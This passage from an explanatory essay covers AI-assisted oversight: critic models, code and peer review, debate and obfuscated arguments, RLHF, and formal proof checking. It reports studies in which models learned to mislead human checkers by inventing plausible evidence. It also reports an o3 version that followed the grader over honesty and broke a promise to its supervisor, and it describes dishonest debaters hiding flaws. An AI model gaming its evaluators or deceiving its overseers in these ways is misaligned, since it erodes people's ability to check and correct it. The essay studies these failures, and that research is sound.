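Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model could detect flaws in summaries with how well it could state them in critiques. They first chose the better summary in each pair using the model's estimates of how likely each was to contain a flaw. They then chose using the model's critiques, after a person had judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Using the estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink in larger models.

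The model therefore seems to have detected problems that its critiques left out, so someone who sees only the critiques wouldn't be told about them. The estimates may have used indirect clues, such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries were often poor. The gap also depended on the task, and the critiques did better than the estimates on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

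Some criticisms are no easier to check than the answer itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change, which may raise economic questions that are just as hard to settle.

### Catching more and inventing more

Two years later, another OpenAI team studied critiques of code rather than summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and training made CriticGPT more likely to write the kind they rated highly.

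CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. OpenAI had told the people who inserted the bugs to favour ones that an earlier critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for CriticGPT. But the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge a task needed, such as how a particular software library works, so specialists might have done better.

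CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. In general, the critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also found more real ones, because a longer list of claims is more likely to include both. A critic also has a criterion for reporting a bug, which McAleese and colleagues could adjust by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing one by a mix of predicted quality and length. Giving length more weight increased the number of both real and nonexistent bugs reported. Training could improve both results at once, as CriticGPT found more real bugs and reported fewer nonexistent ones than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

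Whether a longer list of flaws is worth having depends on who checks it. Suppose a cautious critic reports two flaws per program, of which 80% are real, and a bolder one reports five, of which half are real. A checker who accepts 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the invented ones would accept about 1.4 real and 0.1 invented flaws per program from the cautious critic, and about 2.3 real and 0.8 invented from the bolder one. The bolder critic is then the better choice if missing a bug does at least as much harm as reporting a false one.

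McAleese and colleagues tested such a filter by letting contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented or trivial bugs, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone. CriticGPT by itself did not achieve that combination at any setting, so the contractors' edits improved on what it could do alone.

Contractors often removed the critic's comments but less often wrote new ones, so their contribution came mostly from deletion. We would expect this if people can reject a stated flaw by recognition but must search to find a missing one.

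The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some people who saw a critique may also have accepted a false criticism. Still, the critic evidently directed people to answers worth rechecking.

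### Where reviewers look

Reviewers who start from an AI's comments may stop looking for problems elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from misleading documentation to logic errors, in 12 short programs. Developers reviewed the programs alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a full list of the planted problems, which they believed an AI had written.

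| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on the supplied list | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems that developers added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

(The first three rows are averages per review, and the percentages are medians.)

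Developers given GPT-4's review found no more of the planted problems than developers working alone, who found about half. The reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average. If these had been unrelated to the problems developers found alone, the two sets together would have covered about 71%.

If developers kept every planted problem on GPT-4's list, they found only about 14% of the ones it had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Developers working alone would have found about half of those, assuming the missed problems were no harder than the rest. The review raised the share they found by about 50 points for the problems it listed and lowered it by about 36 for the others. The break-even formula requires coverage above 42% for such a list to help, and GPT-4's coverage was right at that level. The complete list shows how much a better critic could help, but not whether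 developers could have rejected false criticisms, because it contained none.

These estimates are rough because the experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition. The results of its statistical model are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. The evidence about where developers looked is clearer. They commented on many different parts of a program when they worked alone, but stayed close to the lines the AI mentioned when they had its review.

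Developers with GPT-4's review reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two independent developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, while the other problems GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Neither kind of list saved time, because developers had to check each comment against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted her own comments. They did not test this, but it should work better for finding flaws than for making diagnoses, because a reviewer can add a flaw to her list and keep the others, while a doctor who adopts a late suggestion has to give up the diagnosis she already committed to.

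### Critiques of scientific papers

Readers who share a critique may also reach more similar conclusions. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same ChatGPT critique of a paper that an AI conference had rejected. The critique contained no score. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

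Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation. With one paper and four readers, the result could easily be due to chance. Two of the four also didn't consult the paper, and people who know little about a paper may well choose a score near the middle. The critique doesn't seem to have determined the rating, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when asked to infer a score from the same critique.

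If the effect is real, it would weaken the main reason for having several reviewers, which is that they make different mistakes. Four reviewers who all rely on one critique may repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would then make the verdict look more certain than it is.

AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, tried AI reviews on a much bigger scale. For its 2026 meeting, each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of the people involved. The system examined each paper in five stages, which covered areas such as correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own review. It cost less than a dollar per paper.

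Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

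Those answers suggest that people and the AI miss different things, as complementarity requires. However, they are volunteers' opinions, and nobody counted the errors in the papers. Only 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% disagreed that it had. This is weak evidence against anchoring, because a reviewer who focuses on the AI's points may not realise that she would otherwise have looked elsewhere.

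### Checking the criticisms first

Since AI critics invent flaws, a system can check each criticism before it affects what a person sees. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a system for mathematics in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. An AI can generate many solutions to a problem, but few may be valid. An expert who reads them all will spend most of her time on invalid ones, yet a filter that discards a valid solution could lose a discovery. The researchers therefore use what they call one-sided verification, in which they try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

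The system first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each of its halves and quarters. In a separate step, the language model judges each proposed error individually, voting 16 times on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Each error's score is its share of votes against the solution, and the solution's score is the highest of these. The system rejects solutions whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

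On research-level problems, the same model was much better at judging single proposed errors than whole solutions, with an area under the curve of 0.90 versus 0.68. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and 0.7. The gap fits the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, but the two tests used different material, so it may partly reflect proposed errors that were easy to dismiss.

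Suppose p is the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and M the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, an expert has to read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / [p(1 − M)]

solutions. On the research-level problems with M at 5%, the system rejected 58% of the invalid solutions. The model rejected only 36% when it voted repeatedly on whole solutions. If one solution in ten is valid, the expert would read about 5.0 solutions for each valid one with the new filter, 7.1 with voting and 10 with no filter.

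On average across the tests, the system left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did. With extra training for the step that checks proposed errors, the reduction was 57%. Nie and colleagues calculated these reductions from benchmark results and did not measure how long experts took. They also set the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure performance, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. The system could not confirm a serious error in the invalid solutions that remained, so experts may take longer to reject them.

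Invented flaws are especially harmful in this design because one confirmed error is enough to reject a solution. If the system proposes 20 false errors in a valid solution and wrongly confirms each with a probability of 1%, it has an 18% chance of rejecting the solution. On one set of competition problems, training raised the share of invalid solutions the system could reject without also rejecting a valid one from 0% to 86%.

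Using stronger models, the system found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts only had to confirm the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions held after revision. The system also helped an AI problem-solver prove three open conjectures in an area related to the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with other fields.

### Debate

A person who reads a single critique sees only one side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and try to refute each other before a judge. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, so the honest side tends to win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question herself. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for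 one answer that may be wrong.

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words and questions with two possible answers. Fourteen writers read the stories and argued for the right or the wrong answer, with up to three short quotations in support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to look at each story and decide. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

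Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. Those who said they had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. The raters who checked Gemini's sentences also did better with quotations but not with opposing arguments.

The two sides in this experiment wrote their arguments independently, so neither could answer the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still performed about as well without the arguments as with them.

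Debate did better when the judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate before human judges who saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. That 28-point gap includes the benefit of seeing parts of the story, so the 10-point lead over consultancy in the 2023 study is a better guide to what debate itself adds.

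Debate helps more when the text is hidden from the judge, because the honest debater can show her evidence that she can verify but couldn't have found. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a plot. One debater quotes a sentence in which he seems surprised, and the other quotes the next sentence, in which he admits he was pretending. If software confirms that both quotations are genuine, the judge can settle the question by reading two sentences. A judge who has the whole story could find those sentences herself, so the debaters only save her the search. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review these experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and likewise conclude that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

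Part of the remaining advantage may come from hearing both sides, whether or not they answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were right on hard questions 56.7% of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0% after hearing a separate consultant for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. Hearing two consultants therefore gave more than half of the improvement that debate gave over one consultant. On easy questions, judges did almost as well with two consultants as with a debate (82.2% against 82.5%).

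### When the judge can see everything

Quoting hidden text doesn't help when the judge can already see all the material, as with a program or a logic puzzle. Elasky and colleagues studied such tasks, also with AI judges, so their results apply to people only by analogy. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

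The judges' score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, in which a single advocate addresses the judge, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Consultancy mostly made judges more willing to agree. With debate, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved in those three pairs was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and the share of right ones they rejected was about the same, so these judges were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

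Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it gave after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. In the successful pairs, the figure after a debate was at least 91%. The study had only five pairs, and each had both conditions or neither, so it can't show which one mattered.

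Every model, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, was better at checking solutions than at producing them. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. The fact that checking is easier than solving is therefore not enough for a pair to succeed. The critic must also have information the judge lacks, and the judge must do the checking.

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the benefit. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For a single decision on a task like this, one independent critique seems to help about as much as a full debate and takes less work.

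### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to show where the other has gone wrong. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a way this can fail, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, even if she doesn't know where. Her opponent may be confident the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake.

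Suppose the argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is only 37%, yet the opponent cannot point to any step that looks wrong. If the judge examines one step, it will almost certainly be sound. If she distrusted long arguments in general, she would also doubt true conclusions that need them, and a dishonest debater could dismiss a valid proof by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

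A judge can't recognize a flaw as real until somebody has proposed it, so training AIs to win debates could reward them for arguments whose mistakes nobody can locate. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a form of debate to address this. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability, so it can cast doubt on the whole argument without naming the faulty step. The theoretical guarantee needs further assumptions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

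## Models trained on what human checkers approve

In most of the experiments described so far, people's judgements of the AI's candidates did not change the AI. But developers also train AI systems on such judgements so that the systems produce more of what people approve. If people make mistakes, training can reward answers that exploit those mistakes.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, inferred the reward from people's choices instead. One of their aims was to teach tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but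 not necessarily demonstrate it".

Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Demonstrating the movement joint by joint would be very hard, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, using clips that lasted one or two seconds. The robot could then do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

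The comparisons train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much reward each moment of a clip deserves. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the method assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If one clip's predicted reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 88%, or 84% if, as the researchers assumed, there is a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and people compare new clips of its attempts. People judged less than 1% of the robot's practice because the reward model scored the rest.

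The standard versions of the robot tasks penalised using too much force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see the force in a clip. They also tested a reward model that received comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. A program had made those comparisons without error, so the problem was relying on old feedback after the player's behaviour had changed.

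Developers now train chatbots with RLHF by having people compare answers instead of video clips. It is much harder to tell whether a medical answer or a long program is correct than whether a robot has done a backflip.

### The case for easy checking, and its critics

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the backflip, was working at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He starts from the claim that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. If so, a person can supervise an AI about as capable as she is. AI assistants, such as critics that point out bugs, can then help her evaluate work she couldn't judge alone, and her verdicts can train systems to do harder work.

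He doesn't expect this to work indefinitely. It only has to work until AI systems can do useful alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. People would then mostly evaluate that research instead of doing it themselves.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one and still be too inaccurate to rely on. People who judge a model's current answers accurately may also become less accurate at judging its answers once it has been trained on their verdicts.

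Leike supports the opening claim with varied examples. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe that many NP problems can't be solved quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, may take more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

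Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. NP problems are defined as those whose solutions can be checked quickly, so they don't show how many real tasks have that property. In the conference example, two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, and two committees can also both accept a bad paper.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't test a nutritional supplement without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw somebody has hidden in it.

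The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such failures are the norm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most of the goods in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to do better. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem.

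Wentworth thinks checking is often difficult because the checker can't say what she wants. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best for his long-term values, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Stating precisely what a contractor's program should do can take as much work as writing the program.

Commenters on the post point out that a buyer with limited time doesn't need the best fridge, only one that is worth the money. Another commenter notes that a reviewer can refuse anything she can't follow. The danger is then work that she understands well enough to judge confidently but judges wrongly, which this commenter expects to be rare with a good reviewer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often bad work has only flaws that the checker wouldn't think to look for.

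*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect many such flaws in research by AI systems. Their mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may miss even those that are easy to correct. Some of their arguments may be too hard for human reviewers to assess. In most fields, later experiments often expose errors that reviewers missed, but that is little help if people have to get a decision right the first time.

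### When most candidates are bad

How much a checker's approval is worth depends on what she has to choose from. If p is the share of candidates that are good, and H and F are again the shares of good and bad ones she accepts, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good candidates (H = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (F = 0.2). If half the candidates are good, she accepts on average 45 good ones and 10 bad ones in every hundred, so 82% of what she accepts is good. If only one in twenty is good, she accepts 4.5 good ones and 19 bad ones, and the share falls to 19% even though her skill hasn't changed.

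Generating more candidates of the same quality doesn't make the answer she accepts more likely to be good. If an AI keeps proposing candidates until she accepts one, the chance that it is good is given by the same formula. For that chance to reach 90% when one candidate in twenty is good, she would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of the bad ones.

That calculation treats F as fixed, but if a model trains on the answers she accepts, F can rise as the model's wrong answers become more convincing. The table keeps H at 0.9.

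| Bad candidates accepted (F) | Good share of what she accepts, p = 0.5 | Good share of what she accepts, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 20% | 82% | 19% |
| 40% | 69% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |

In the last row she accepts bad candidates as often as good ones, so her checking achieves nothing. With p at 0.05, her approval rate rises from 23.5% to 61.5% as F goes from 20% to 60%, so a developer who tracked only approval would wrongly think the model had improved.

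Training a model for approval rewards it for raising the approval rate, which is pH + (1 − p)F. Raising p by one percentage point raises this rate by H − F, or 0.7 points in the example with F at 20%. Raising F by one point raises it by 1 − p, which is 0.5 points when half the answers are good and 0.95 when one in twenty is. On easy tasks, then, the model gains more approval from a point of accuracy than from a point of persuasiveness, while on hard tasks it gains more from persuasiveness. The reward for accuracy also shrinks as F rises. Whether accuracy or persuasiveness improves will depend on how easily the model can improve each.

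### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured F before and after training, using two tasks whose right answers they already knew. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

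The researchers trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the story questions, they used either a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

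| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models got barely any better at the tasks themselves. With the task-specific reward, people ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin. (The share of wrong answers approved covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

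People got worse even though they tried just as hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. On the stories, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less often, which weakened a clue that had helped people in the study by Si and colleagues. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

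Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had detected programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. It did hardly better than chance on faulty programs from a model given ordinary training. As with planted errors in medical advice, success at detecting deliberate flaws may not carry over to unintended ones.

However, the study has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the stories were cut so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right.

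Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general reward, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full text. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original setup, it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the training with the other two rewards. They did find that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut off.

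This fits the arithmetic. If a model can't raise p, it can gain approval only by raising F or by making its right answers more convincing. If it can become more accurate, that may be the easier way to win approval. The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training on tasks a model can learn. It may be a better guide to tasks beyond the model's ability, because a model that lacks the ability to answer a question is in much the same position as one that lacks the story. People are also likely to find those tasks the hardest to check.

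### Following the grader

A model could do well in training either by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever is rewarded by the grader, which scores its work and is often an automatic program. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell them apart.

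Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's.

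To test the method, the researchers first trained separate models to please the grader, users and the leadership. The method usually identified whom a model was trained to please, though it often failed for the one trained to please users. The researchers then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capability training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, the leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

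Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewarded finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewarded honesty |
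|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise far more reliably than the early one when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A safety test under those conditions would have made the late version look more honest.

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the main effect came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general. They also can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured the grader. OpenAI's released models go through safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often those models break promises.

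The grader in this study was automatic, but the result matters for human checkers too. If a model's behaviour depends on its prediction of what the checker will reward, good behaviour on the cases she checks is weak evidence about the cases she doesn't. A checker who knows she misses certain flaws can't assume those flaws are as rare as the ones she catches.

### AI judges of research

If people can't check enough work themselves, they could have an AI do it. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can spot flaws in plans for AI experiments. They took designs from well-regarded published papers and had a language model add one methodological flaw to a copy of each. A typical edit changed only 2% of the text. It might give one method more tuning than the method it was compared with, or let test data leak into training. The model being tested saw both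 versions and had to pick the sounder one.

The benchmark contains 1,858 such pairs. Judges often changed their answer when the two designs swapped places, so the main score counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Guessing would score 25%. The best models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 78% to 79%.

They may be somewhat better than that suggests. The researchers had already removed pairs that several models found easy, and after reviewing a sample with human experts, they estimated that only 86% of the pairs had a real and consequential flaw. But someone reviewing a real proposal doesn't have a nearly identical sound version to compare it with. When models scored each design by itself, Opus 5, again the best, gave the sound version the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

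Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. A judge with that sensitivity and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would accept about 64% of sound designs and 36% of flawed ones. If one design in twenty were sound, about 8% of the designs it accepted would be sound. This assumes that every flawed design is as subtly flawed as those in the benchmark, but many real ones would be easier to reject.

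The models often identified the relevant issue but didn't treat it as decisive. They excused flawed designs for being more detailed, disclosing their approach or following common practice. Two models that Ebadian and colleagues tested on the harder pairs did substantially better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. This resembles Wentworth's point about knowing what to look for. Nobody had optimized the flawed designs to appeal to these judges, and a model trained on their approval might produce flawed designs that they found harder to reject.

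### When a computer does the checking

Easy checking works best for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof that sounds convincing but has a gap fails. If the checker accepts no bad proofs, F is zero, and the selection formula gives 100% for any p above zero. An AI can then produce a thousand bad attempts for each good one without lowering the quality of the accepted proofs.

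In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University that helped build the software behind it. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year to finish it.

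She doesn't have to read it. According to Anthropic's technical report, people contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements and the proofs. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste their time, but it couldn't make the final result wrong, because Lean checks that the theorem follows from what came before. Lean also lists the assumptions a proof uses, which would expose a proof that had assumed something false. This proof used only Lean's three standard assumptions.

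The person still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended. If it were false, no sound proof of it could exist, so the greater danger is a statement that is true but too weak. One that covered only exponents divisible by 3, for example, would follow from a case that mathematicians settled long ago. For Fermat's Last Theorem this check is easy, and software also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. (The checking program must be sound too: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that allowed a bogus proof, which Lean's developers fixed within five days.)

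Other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, take much more work to state. In a discussion of how to state it in Lean (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), Mario Carneiro complained about definitions that are technically true but unhelpful, such as "the simple group with this many elements". Johan Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

A task resembles computer-checked proof to the extent that we can specify in advance exactly what counts as success. Sudoku qualifies, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and so does finding the factors of 8,051. Wei's other examples include the code for a large website, since anyone can quickly see whether the site works. But a visitor learns little from this about whether the site is secure. A program that sorts a list is much closer to a proof, because a few lines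 can define a correctly sorted list.

Nobody has such a statement for a diagnosis or a research design. The designs in *Tampered ML* could all have run without error and produced numbers, and the flaw was that those numbers wouldn't have supported the intended claim. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some types are easier to evaluate than others. Lean could check the proof of a theorem about a training method, but it is much less clear how to write a formal statement that a model keeps its promises even when it expects a grader to reward breaking them.
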